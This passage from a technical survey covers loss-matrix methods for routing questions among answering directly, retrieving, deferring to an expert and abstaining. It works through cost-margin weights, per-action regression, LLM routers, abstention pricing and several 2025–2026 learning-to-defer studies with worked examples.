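The router cannot distinguish the two questions, so it has to give them the same shares. Deferring gets the largest share and has the lowest mean loss.

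For each copy, logistic regression adds the copy's weight times −log of the share of its label to the training loss. The four copies of one question therefore contribute

− Σ_a (max_j ℓ(x,j) − ℓ(x,a)) · log s_a

This is the general loss of Mozannar and Sontag, with four actions replacing the K labels and deferral. Their consistency proof also covers this case. In the example, the row maxima average 1.525, and each action's mean weight is 1.525 minus its mean loss. Any software that accepts weighted examples can minimise this loss.

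Consistency concerns the best of all possible functions, but this router is limited to linear functions of its 12 to 41 inputs. Jiang and colleagues also add an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients. The penalty does not depend on the cost-margin weights, so doubling every loss in the matrix halves the penalty's relative influence. This can change the fitted router even though the best action for each question stays the same.

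The copies add no information. On HallusionBench, four-fifths of the 920 questions produce 2,944 copies for training, but only 736 of the questions behind them are independent. If the copies are made before the data is split, all copies of a question need to stay on the same side of the split so that the router isn't tested on questions it has already seen.

### How a large loss hides small differences

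On question B, answering directly has a weight of 0.95 and retrieving has 0.90. If every input were like B, the shares at the minimum would be 0.347 for answering directly, 0.329 for retrieving and 0.324 for deferring. The order is right, but a router trained on a few hundred questions could easily reverse it.

The shares are this close because abstaining has a loss of 1.00, and each weight is the gap between an action's loss and the largest loss in the row. Including a clearly bad action therefore makes the good ones harder to tell apart. Without abstention, the largest loss on question B would be 0.115, the weights would be 0.065, 0.015 and 0, and answering directly would get 81 percent of the total.

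This matters little for question B, where retrieving instead of answering adds only 0.05 to the loss. It matters more if the designer assigns a very large loss to one dangerous outcome. Lin's *A Simple Cost-sensitive Multiclass Classification Algorithm Using One-versus-one Comparisons* gives an example of four options with costs of 0, 1, 1 and 334. Their weights are 334, 333, 333 and 0, so the best option gets only 33.4 percent of the total weight. The training data show clearly that the fourth option is bad but give almost no information about which of the others to prefer.

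### Why labelling the cheapest action fails

A simpler approach is to label each training question with the action that had the lowest loss, and train a classifier on those labels. This can fail even with two actions, because the labels record which action was better but not by how much. Suppose the router can only answer directly or defer, and 60 percent of a group of similar-looking inputs are like question B. Most of the labels are then "direct", so the classifier answers directly for the whole group, with a mean loss of 0.85. The mean loss from deferring would have been 0.115.

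Weighting each label by its lead over the runner-up fixes this. Question A then counts toward deferring with weight 1.935, and question B counts toward answering directly with weight 0.065, so the classifier defers. With two actions, these weights equal the cost-margin weights, because the worse action always gets a weight of 0.

With three actions, the repair no longer works. Suppose two kinds of input look the same to the router and are equally common, with the losses in the first two rows of this table:

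| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses on the first kind | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Losses on the second kind | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean weight, cheapest action weighted by its lead | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean cost-margin weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Action 3 has the lowest mean loss, but it never has the lowest loss on any single input, so it never appears as a label. The classifier therefore cannot learn to choose it, no matter how much training data there is. Cost-margin weights give action 3 weight on both kinds of input because it is a good second choice on each, and the router selects it.

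Abstention is often like action 3. On a given question, it turns out to have the lowest loss only if answering directly, retrieving and deferring all have losses above 1.00. But it can have the lowest average loss when each of those actions succeeds on some questions and fails badly on others, and the router can't predict which will happen.

Jiang and colleagues use cheapest-action labels in one of their partition routers, a shallow decision tree. The tree uses the labels only to divide the inputs into groups. It then assigns each group the action with the lowest mean loss, so it would choose action 3 for a group of the two kinds of input in the table.

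The tree can still miss a useful split. Suppose a second region of inputs is the same size as the first and differs only in that action 3 has a loss of 0.9. The labels are divided evenly between actions 1 and 2 in both regions, so the tree has no basis for separating the regions. In the combined group, action 3 has a mean loss of 0.65, so the tree chooses action 1 or 2, with a mean loss of 0.5. Separating the regions would reduce the average loss to 0.45.

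### The origin of the weights

Cost-margin weights predate learning to defer. Zadrozny and colleagues (2003) developed cost-proportionate weighting, which weights each training example in proportion to the cost of a mistake on it. For learners that cannot use weights, they proposed keeping each example with a probability proportional to its weight. With two options, cost-proportionate weighting covers every cost-sensitive problem, since only the difference between the two costs matters.

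Abe and colleagues (2004) extended the idea to more options with data-space expansion, which makes one weighted copy of each example per option. As Lin presents it, the copies have the same weights as in row replication. A logistic regression fitted to the expanded data minimises the same formula as the cost-sensitive loss that Mozannar and Sontag described as new when they used these weights for deferral 16 years later.

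Lin derives the weights by rewriting a cost-sensitive problem as ordinary classification. In ordinary classification, every option costs 1 except the correct one, which costs 0. Suppose we treat each option a as the correct one with weight q_a and add up the results. Option a then costs the sum of all the weights minus q_a. For these costs to match the original row up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice, we need

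q_a = C − ℓ(x,a)

for some number C. The weights can't be negative, so C must be at least the largest loss in the row. Lin proves that the smallest permitted C gives the weights with the lowest entropy, meaning that they come as close as possible to a single clear label. If all the losses in a row are equal, every weight is 0 and the example drops out.

A larger C leaves the order of the actions unchanged but makes the weights more even. If we set C to 2.05 for both questions in the running example, deferring would still have the largest share, but that share would fall from 0.457 to 0.373. Narasimhan and colleagues' loss, which uses 1 + c0 as the largest cost on every example, smooths the labels in the same way.

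According to Lin, data-space expansion performed poorly when used directly in Abe and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the same input appears with several conflicting labels, which many learners handle badly. Logistic regression should suffer less, because it outputs a share for each label and can therefore represent a compromise between them.

### Comparing actions in pairs

Lin's own solution is to train a separate classifier for each pair of options. For options i and j, the expanded data contain two copies of the same input with conflicting labels. Lin keeps the copy with the larger weight and reduces its weight by the other copy's weight. The remaining copy is labelled with the lower-cost option and weighted by the difference in cost. On a new input, each classifier votes for one option of its pair, and the option with the most votes is chosen.

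This removes the influence of the worst action. In the comparison between answering directly and retrieving, question B becomes an example labelled "direct" with a weight of 0.05, whatever the loss of abstaining. The method also handles the three-action example. Between actions 1 and 3, the first kind of input favours action 1 by 0.4 and the second favours action 3 by 0.6, so action 3 wins. Action 3 beats action 2 in the same way.

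The drawback is that the method needs many classifiers, 6 for four actions and 45 for ten. In Lin's experiments, it performed about as well as weighted all-pairs, an earlier pairwise method, and often had the lowest test cost of all the methods compared.

Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005), in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, designed weighted all-pairs to limit the expected cost of its choices. The method first subtracts the smallest cost in each row from every cost in that row. If the pairwise classifier has an error rate of at most ε, the expected cost of the final choice is at most 2ε times the expected sum of the costs in a row. After the subtraction, the costs add up to 4.305 for question A and 1.065 for question B, or 2.685 on average. An error rate of 5 percent would guarantee an expected loss within 0.27 of that of the best choices in hindsight.

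The method weights each pair of options by the difference between their values, because the guarantee doesn't hold if the weights are plain differences in cost. To compute an option's value, the method ranks the options by cost and takes each increase from the lowest-cost option up to that one. It divides each increase by the number of options with lower costs than the one the increase leads to, then adds up the results.

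On the first kind of input in the three-action example, action 3 has a value of 0.4, and action 2 has a value of 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. The first kind of input favours action 1 over action 3 by 0.4, but the second kind favours action 3 over action 1 by only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Action 1 therefore beats action 3, and by symmetry action 2 does too, so even the best possible pairwise classifier would lead to the wrong action. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a classifier still makes many errors on individual inputs, and the theorem's guarantee is weak when the error rate is high.

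Beygelzimer and colleagues compared their method, weighted all-pairs, with estimating the probability of each label and choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. They used seven standard datasets and 20 artificial cost settings. With boosted naive Bayes as the learner and one classifier per pair, weighted all-pairs had a lower average cost on three datasets, a higher one on three, and nearly the same one on the seventh. These results give no general reason to prefer weighted labels to explicit estimates.

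### Predicting the loss of each action

Per-action regression estimates the losses directly. Jiang and colleagues train one regressor on each column of the loss matrix, and the router takes the action with the smallest predicted loss. Each regressor is a sum of up to 200 shallow decision trees, and each new tree fits part of the error left by the earlier ones.

A regressor that minimises the squared error over all possible functions predicts the mean loss given the input. For questions A and B, the router would therefore defer. Abstaining needs no regressor, since its loss is always 1.00.

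The two implementations differ in training loss and model type. Row replication uses a linear model and per-action regression uses trees, so a difference in their results could come from the loss or the model.

Suppose that every prediction for an input is within ε of the true expected loss. Write L(a) for the expected loss of action a, P(a) for its prediction, â for the action with the smallest prediction and a* for the best action. Then

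L(â) ≤ P(â) + ε ≤ P(a*) + ε ≤ L(a*) + 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because â has the smallest prediction. The chosen action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. For example, if two actions have expected losses of 0.50 and 0.89 and predicted losses of 0.70 and 0.69, both errors are 0.2 and the router picks the action that is 0.39 worse, just under the bound of 0.4.

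The router always chooses the best action if the gap in loss between that action and the next best is more than 2ε. In the running example, deferring leads by 0.735, so the router still defers when its loss predictions are off by up to 0.36. If the router could recognise question B, choosing correctly between answering directly and retrieving would require errors below 0.025, but the wrong choice would add only 0.05 to the loss.

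In practice, no regressor keeps its error below a small ε on every input. As with threshold correction, the excess loss is at most the sum of the errors for the chosen action and the best one, which also gives a bound for average errors:

average excess loss ≤ √(2 · Σ_a mean squared error of P(a))

The errors here are measured from the expected loss, not from the individual losses in the matrix. If the three answering actions each have a mean squared error of 0.01 and the loss of abstaining is known, the excess loss is at most √0.06, or about 0.24. More accurate regressors therefore lower the bound on the router's excess loss, but the bound counts errors on every action, including those no sensible router would choose.

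*One-sided Support Vector Regression for Multiclass Cost-sensitive Classification* (Tu and Lin, 2010) proposed a different regression loss. It penalises cost predictions that are too high for the lowest-cost option or too low for the others, because only those errors can lead to a wrong choice.

However, this loss again depends on which action has the lowest cost on each input. In the three-action example, it is minimised by any predictions between 0 and 1 for actions 1 and 2 and any prediction of 0.4 or more for action 3. Predictions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore minimise the loss but lead to the wrong action. With squared error, the minimum is at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the router chooses action 3.

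### Why the chosen prediction is too low

Even if each regressor is right on average, the smallest of several predictions tends to be too low, because an action is more likely to be chosen when its loss is underestimated. Suppose two actions both have an expected loss of 0.5, and each prediction is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The smaller prediction is 0.4 in three cases out of four and 0.6 in the fourth, so it averages 0.45. With four such actions, the smallest prediction averages about 0.41.

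Averaging the predicted losses for the chosen actions therefore makes a router look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by scoring their routers on the actual losses for held-out questions.

The same effect makes a router abstain too rarely. The loss of abstaining is known exactly, while the predictions for the three answering actions contain errors. Suppose each answering action has an expected loss of 1.05 and its prediction is 0.1 too high or too low. Abstaining is then the best choice, but the router abstains only if all three predictions are too high, which happens one time in eight. With only one answering action, it would abstain half the time.

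The regressors learn from the same questions and features, so their errors are probably not independent, which makes the effect smaller. The effect is still a concern when answering and abstaining have similar losses. On HallusionBench, the answering actions have mean losses between 1.085 and 1.136.

### Changing prices without retraining

Jiang and colleagues train the regressors on the total loss, so changing the weights on errors, risk or computation requires new regressors. This is avoidable, because the expected total is a weighted sum of three expected parts:

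E[ℓ(x,a) | x] = w_c · P(a is wrong | x) + w_h · E[risk | x] + w_k · operating cost

A designer can train one model to predict correctness and another to predict risk for each answering action, and apply the weights afterwards. The designer does not need to predict the operating cost because it is fixed for each action here. The table shows the correct predictions for questions A and B, and the expected loss at two prices of computation.

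| | Direct | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected risk | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating cost | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Expected loss, w_k = 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
| Expected loss, w_k = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Deferring is the best action until w_k reaches 1/2.3, or about 0.43, and abstaining is best above that. The predictions are the same for every value of w_k.

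Row replication requires refitting the router when prices change, because new prices change the weights of the copies and the new shares cannot be calculated from the old ones. Refitting a logistic regression on a thousand questions takes very little time, though, so avoiding a refit matters mainly for routers that take a lot of time or compute to train.

Per-action regression also makes it easier to add an action, such as a newly released expert model. The designer runs the new model on the training questions and fits regressors for it, and the existing ones remain valid. With row replication, a new action competes for the same shares and may change the largest loss in a row, so the designer has to refit the whole router.

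### Routers that choose between language models

Many routers for language models work in nearly the same way. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), describe the common approach, which gives model t on query x the utility

utility = a_x(t) − λ · c_x(t)

where a is the quality of the answer, c is the cost of producing it, and λ is the price that the user puts on cost. One set of predictors estimates quality and another estimates cost, and the router picks the model with the highest estimated utility. This is per-action regression with the signs reversed and no term for risk. The actions are all models, so the router chooses who answers but not whether to answer.

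Tsiourvas and colleagues object that the errors of separate predictors can compound, especially as designers add more quantities to predict, such as response time. The 2ε bound supports this objection in the worst case. If the predicted quality is off by at most 0.05 and λ times the predicted cost is off by at most 0.02, the estimated utility can be off by up to 0.07, and the chosen action can be up to 0.14 worse than the best one.

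But predicting the parts separately can be as accurate as predicting the total. With least-squares linear regression on the same inputs, the separate predictions add up to exactly the prediction for the total. A better argument against regression is that it penalizes errors in every model's predicted quality, even where the choice between models is obvious.

Their other objection is to the data. Both of the methods that Jiang and colleagues adapted need a full loss matrix, but a company's logs usually contain only the answer from the one model that handled each query. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore estimate the missing utilities with a doubly robust estimator. For each model, it starts from a regression prediction r. For the model that actually answered, it adds a correction,

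(observed utility − r) / p

where p is the estimated probability that the old router would send such a query to that model. The estimates are right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

The simpler of the two training losses labels each query with the model that has the highest estimated utility and trains a classifier on those labels. Like labels that record only the lowest-cost action, these labels omit how much better the best choice is. Suppose model A always has a utility of 0.7, while model B has a utility of 1 on 60 percent of queries and 0 on the rest, and nothing in the query shows which. The classifier would learn to choose model B because B is the label on most queries, even though B's average utility is only 0.6.

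When model B answered and was right, its estimated utility is 0.6 + 0.4/0.9 = 1.04, and the label is B. In all other cases, the label is A. Model B therefore gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the labels, and the classifier chooses it even though its average utility is only 0.6. All the predictions and probabilities in this example are correct.

Tsiourvas and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best model. The bound falls as the classifier fits its labels better, but no classifier can fit labels well when they are split this evenly. Here the bound stays above 1, so it gives no useful guarantee, since choosing the wrong model loses only 0.1.

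The other training loss avoids the problem. It treats the softmax shares as the probabilities of choosing each model and maximises the average estimated utility, so it uses the sizes of the utilities and not just their order. In the example, this means comparing 0.6 with 0.7 and choosing model A. If every utility is 0 or 1, this loss equals 1 minus the combined share of the correct options, which is the mean absolute error loss from the work on multiple experts. It therefore has the same drawback of a very small gradient when the best option starts with a small share.

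Cost-margin weights and per-action regression would also choose model A if the designer filled the gaps in the loss matrix with doubly robust estimates. Both methods depend on each action's average loss, so errors that average to zero do not change which action is best, though they would make it harder to identify with little data.

Tsiourvas and colleagues tested their methods on two public benchmarks, RouterBench (11 language models) and SPROUT (13 models). They report that their methods consistently outperformed existing ones.

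Training on the final choice has a cost when users differ in the price λ they put on cost, because the router then learns which model is best at one price only. Tsiourvas and colleagues train separate routers at several prices. For a price in between, a further network combines the outputs of the two nearest routers. They justify this by showing that the utility at any price is a weighted average of the utilities at the two nearest prices. That is true of utilities, but a router's output may show only which model is best. Take three invented models:

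| | Quality | Cost | Utility, λ = 0 | Utility, λ = 0.4 | Utility, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A fully trained router chooses only the large model at λ = 0 and only the small model at λ = 1. The network that combines these two routers trains only at those two values of λ, so its training never favours the medium model, which is the best choice at λ = 0.4. A router that predicts quality and cost separately would choose the medium model there without further training.

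## Setting the price of abstaining and retrieving

When a system defers a question, it gets an answer that the designer can compare with the truth. Abstaining produces no answer, so someone has to choose its loss instead of estimating it from data. Retrieving produces evidence, after which the system could still answer, defer or abstain, but the loss matrix has a single entry for retrieving regardless of which it does next.

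### When declining beats answering

In the X-ray example, abstaining, with its loss of 1, beat answering directly once the chance of error exceeded 47.5 percent. That threshold depends on how risky a wrong answer is. Suppose a direct answer is right with probability p, right answers have no risk and wrong ones have risk r. The expected loss of answering is

(1 − p) · (1 + r) + 0.05

Declining is better when this is more than 1, which means

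p < 1 − 0.95 / (1 + r)

| Risk of a wrong answer | Loss of a wrong answer | Decline if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 36.7% |
| 0 | 1.05 | 5% |

Retrieving and deferring use more computation, so they need slightly higher accuracy to beat abstaining. If a wrong answer has a risk of 1, retrieving beats abstaining above 55 percent accuracy, and deferring does so above about 56 percent.

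The last row applies to SMS-Spam, a benchmark of text messages that a filter sorts into spam and legitimate messages, because Jiang and colleagues gave it no risk score. A filter that picks the more probable of two labels is right at least half the time, so at this price it should never decline. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning with three possible answers, every wrong answer has a risk of 0.5. Picking the most probable of three labels is right at least a third of the time, which leaves only the narrow range from 33.3 to 36.7 percent in which declining would pay. (A language model may do worse than a third on some kinds of question, and then it has more reason to decline.)

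Correct answers can also carry risk, which raises the threshold for answering. On HallusionBench, where many correct answers contained unsupported claims, Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that a direct answer had to be right about 75 percent of the time to beat abstaining. The base model was right 67 percent of the time. Always abstaining, with a loss of 1.00, was therefore better than always answering directly, with a mean loss of 1.085. If the loss for abstaining had been 1.1, always answering directly would have been better.

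### Who sets the price

In this formula, whoever deploys the system chooses the weights. An abstention counts as an error, so its loss is w_c, the weight on errors. A designer worried about wrong answers might double w_c to 2, but this also doubles the loss for abstaining. With a risk of 1 for wrong answers, the system would then abstain only below 35 percent accuracy instead of 52.5 percent, so it would answer more of the questions it is likely to get wrong. Doubling w_h, the weight on risk, would instead raise the threshold to 68.3 percent.

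The price of abstaining is easier to set by starting from the lowest acceptable accuracy. If wrong answers have a risk of 1 and the system should answer only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be right, the price should be 2 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45. For 95 percent, it should be 0.15. The right price depends on what happens to the person who gets no answer. Abstaining does little harm to a patient who can ask a doctor the same afternoon but may do a lot to one who can't, so using a single price for all inputs may be a mistake.

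If the price of abstaining is set too low or too high, the system abstains on every input or on none. If the base model's chance of being right ranges from 40 to 95 percent across inputs, the expected loss of answering ranges from 1.25 down to 0.15. A system that can only answer or abstain will then always abstain if the price is below 0.15 and always answer if it is above 1.25.

Adding an expert narrows the useful range of prices for abstaining. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time on every input has an expected loss of 0.215, so the system never abstains if the price of abstaining is higher than that. At the standard price of 1, adding a good expert can therefore eliminate abstention unintentionally. Counting abstentions on validation data would reveal this.

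### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

The user can also set the price. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) gives the system a threshold τ with each question. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ, and abstaining 0. At τ = 0.85, for example, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − τ, so the system should answer when p is above τ. This is Chow's rule with a price of 1 − τ for abstaining.

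The system was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, answering short factual questions without retrieval. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never scored worse than abstaining. Under the rule above, at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, this model lost 13.3 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while a model trained on that rule gained 3.4.

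The main experiment, published in October 2026, compared two ways of learning to abstain. The first used reinforcement learning to change the model that writes the answers. Terven and colleagues tried four variants of this, with three training runs each, at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. In the second, the original model always proposed an answer, and a separate scoring step estimated the chance that it was correct. The system showed the answer only if that estimate was above τ.

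The simplest scorer prompted the original model to judge whether its proposed answer was true, then compared the model's scores for the words "True" and "False". A logistic regression fitted on 500 separate questions converted this comparison into a calibrated probability. The learned selector was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 proposed answers to 2,000 questions to predict which answers were correct, and it was calibrated in the same way.

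The tests used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used. Terven and colleagues calibrated every filter on TriviaQA only. The table shows the scores and the shares of questions answered as averages over the two thresholds, and the error rates for the answers at both thresholds combined.

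| | TriviaQA: points per 100 questions | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions | Answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | +0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original filter, not calibrated | −7.52 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.94 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
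| Original filter, calibrated | +2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector, calibrated | +4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and got fewer of them wrong. It led by 1.83 points (99 percent interval: 1.04 to 2.59). The extra labels alone don't explain the lead, because a logistic regression fitted to the old True/False score with the same 8,000 labels did no better than the calibrated filter.

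Much of the increase in coverage came from the stricter threshold. At τ = 0.85, the calibrated filter released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9 percent, of which 11.3 percent were wrong. At τ = 0.65, both released 40 to 41 percent of answers, but the error rate was 16.2 percent for the selector and 23.0 percent for the filter.

The models trained by reinforcement learning barely responded to the threshold τ. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the best variant answered only 2 percentage points fewer TriviaQA questions, and a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold did about the same. One possible reason, according to Terven and colleagues, is that training compares each sampled response with the average of the others. If every response is an answer, a higher τ lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the comparison cancels out the change. The model learns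 to respond to the threshold only when some responses abstain and others don't.

This is weak evidence against training a model to abstain. The results varied a lot between runs, and every interval for a difference between variants included zero. Each of the twelve runs also used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. Even so, the twelve runs took 23.7 hours in total, while the three selector runs took 1.9 hours.

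No method earned a positive score on NQ-Open, so a system that always abstained would have done better. At τ = 0.85, the selector should have released only answers with at least an 85 percent chance of being right, but a third of the answers it released were marked wrong. The probabilities it learned on TriviaQA were probably too high for NQ-Open.

Part of the shortfall is due to grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −1.20 to −0.40, with an interval that includes zero. A price for abstaining therefore has the intended effect only if the estimated probabilities are accurate on the questions users actually ask.

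### Retrieval leads to another choice

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0.05 for retrieving. The base model has a 50 percent chance of being right. Retrieval is equally likely to find a helpful document, which raises that chance to 90 percent, or a misleading one, which lowers it to 10 percent. The system can detect which kind it has found.

| Policy | Expected loss |
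|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.50 |
| Abstain | 0.30 |
| Retrieve, then always answer | 0.05 + (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 |
| Retrieve, then answer or abstain | 0.05 + (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 |

The best policy is to retrieve, then answer if the document helps and abstain if it doesn't. Retrieval leaves average accuracy at 50 percent, so its only benefit is separating the questions the model can answer from those it can't.

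A one-step loss matrix cannot represent this policy. In the matrix of Jiang and colleagues, retrieval always ends in an answer (in their tests, from a second pass of the same model without external documents). Retrieving would therefore have a mean loss of 0.55 here, and the router would abstain on every question. Adding a column for "retrieve, then abstain" would not help, because that column would have a loss of 0.35 and the router would have to choose between the two columns before retrieving the document.

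The correct value of retrieving is

retrieval cost + E[ min_b E[ℓ(x,b) | x, evidence] | x ]

where b is the action taken after retrieval. The system picks the best action for each possible piece of evidence, and the outer expectation averages over what retrieval might find. The average of the minimum losses is never higher than the minimum of the average losses, so a matrix that commits the system to one later action can only undervalue retrieval.

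The value of retrieval also depends on the price of abstaining. In this example, retrieval is worth a price of 0.05 only if abstaining costs between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, the system should abstain without retrieving, and above 0.8 it should answer without retrieving. Changing either price may therefore change how often the system retrieves and how often it abstains.

The methods for fitting a router to a loss matrix still work if the designer uses a second router to fill the retrieval column. The designer first trains this second router, which sees the question and the evidence and chooses what to do next. Each retrieval entry is the loss of that router's choice plus the cost of retrieval.

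It would be wrong to enter the lowest loss that any later action achieved on each training question. In the example, that would mean answering whenever the answer is right and abstaining otherwise, for an average loss of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. No real system could achieve this, because the evidence does not fully reveal whether the answer is right. For the same reason, the second router's losses should come from questions it was not trained on.

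### Training the classifier that sees the new evidence

The problem of whether to acquire more information before deciding predates language models. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* studied a sequence of classifiers, each of which either labels an example from the measurements so far or passes it to the next stage, where the system takes more measurements at an added cost. The method trains on examples with all the measurements and turns each decision to pass an example on into a binary classification problem.

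Regol, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Is the acquisition worth the cost?*, trained two such classifiers jointly. One sees the features x and can either choose a label or pay a cost c to consult the other, which sees x and additional features z. The loss is 1 for a wrong label, plus c if the system consulted the second classifier. With the best possible classifiers, paying is worthwhile when the expected fall in the chance of error is more than c:

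(1 − max_y P(y | x)) − E[1 − max_y P(y | x, z) | x] > c

New evidence can be much more useful if the second classifier is trained on it. Suppose the question in the retrieval example has only two possible answers. When one answer has a 10 percent chance of being right, the other has a 90 percent chance, and a classifier trained on documents like these would switch to the other answer. Its error would be 10 percent whichever document it got, and the expected loss would be 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, lower than for any policy in the table.

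Regol and colleagues derived a surrogate based on the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct label leads by a sufficient margin. They proved that a method consistent for this surrogate is also consistent for the true loss. In the applications they describe, large pretrained models supply the features, so joint training only has to train the classifiers on top. Their loss has no term for abstaining, though, so the system has to answer even when the extra features don't help.

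### Choosing an expert and its evidence together

The best evidence to acquire may depend on which expert will use it. *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and one source of advice for that expert, such as a retrieved document or the output of a tool. Advice is worth acquiring when it is expected to reduce the expert's error by more than the advice costs. The system can also choose no advice, so making advice available never raises the lowest achievable loss.

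It seems natural to train one set of scores for choosing the expert and another for choosing the advice. Take two invented experts and one document, with expected losses that include all the fees:

| | Without the document | With the document | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Expert B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Expert A looks better if the router compares the experts without the document or compares their averages. The system would then retrieve the document for expert A and have a loss of 0.28, whereas expert B with the document has a loss of 0.10. The Bayes-optimal rule compares the experts after giving each one its best advice.

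Montreuil and colleagues proved that a broad family of surrogates with separate scores for experts and advice is inconsistent, even with two experts and a single source of advice.

Their solution treats each pair of expert and advice as one action and trains a single set of scores over all the actions. With three experts and four sources of advice, plus the option of no advice, there are 15 actions. They proved that the surrogate loss used for training is consistent, with a bound on the excess loss.

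The theorem doesn't rule out every method that splits the problem into parts. A later version of the paper, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, estimates each pair's error separately, using one action without advice as the reference. For every other pair, it predicts the chance of error when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong, then averages the two, weighted by how likely the reference is to be right or wrong. If the reference errs 30 percent of the time, and a pair errs on 5 percent of the cases the reference gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong, the pair's predicted error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155.

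The reference is useful when training records contain only some of the paid sources. Every record includes whether the reference was right, so the system can estimate that part of the cost from all the data. In a simulation where each source was available for a quarter of the records, this reduced the variance of the estimated cost by 47.5 percent compared with averaging only the records that had the source.

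The gains on real data were small. One task was checking factual claims from the FEVER dataset with three language models and four ways of retrieving passages. At one setting of the fees, the average loss was 0.576 with the new method and 0.584 with a single set of scores over all the pairs. On a fraud-detection task, the losses were 0.253 and 0.258. All these losses come from development data also used for tuning, so they may be slightly too low.

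This framework alone doesn't solve the retrieval example. The system commits to an expert before it sees the advice, and if that expert always answers, retrieving still has a loss of 0.55. However, an "expert" here can be any decision-making procedure with a measurable loss, so a designer could define one that reads the document and then either answers or abstains. That expert's loss with the document would be 0.25, and the router would choose it.

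### Correcting an answer after buying it

A system can also change the expert's answer before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, October 2026) studies this for numerical predictions that arrive one after another. Its example is a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a remaining error variance of 1. Its mean squared error is then 3² + 1 = 10. If the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 4, ordinary deferral should never use the weather model. Subtracting 3 degrees from the model's forecast reduces its mean squared error to 1, which makes it worth using for any fee below 3.

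In each round, the system either uses its own prediction h or picks an expert and fixes a correction function Δ. It then pays the fee, sees the expert's answer M and predicts

M + Δ(M − h)

A function fixed in advance can still respond to the information the system obtains, because it can make a different correction for each possible answer. The policy "retrieve, then answer if the document helps and abstain if it doesn't" works the same way.

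This is difficult because the system has to learn the corrections while deciding which answers to buy. The weather model's corrected forecasts are still poor early on. If the router evaluated the model by these early losses, it would stop buying the forecasts and get no more data for improving the correction.

The proposed algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, estimates each expert's error after the best correction. It limits the influence of purchases made while its estimates were very uncertain, and it favours experts whose corrected error might still be low. Each correction is a cubic polynomial that combines a fit to that expert's past answers with a fit shared by all experts.

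Montreuil and colleagues compared their method's total cost with that of an ideal system that knows the true probabilities but can use only the same kind of correction. They proved that, with high probability, the excess cost over T rounds grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1), so the average excess per round goes to zero. The proof assumes that a fixed linear model describes how the best corrections depend on the context, and that the expected errors are linear in known features.

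They tested the algorithm on one synthetic series and three weather series, and compared it with seven methods that use the expert's answer unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error plus fees.

| | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-Aware UCB | 0.081 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 2.59 |
| Best method without corrections | 0.083 | 4.61 | 4.02 | 2.64 |

As the fee on the Jena data rose to fifty times its original level, the system went from consulting an expert in 96 percent of rounds to 0.1 percent. The system had the lowest cost at all six fees tested.

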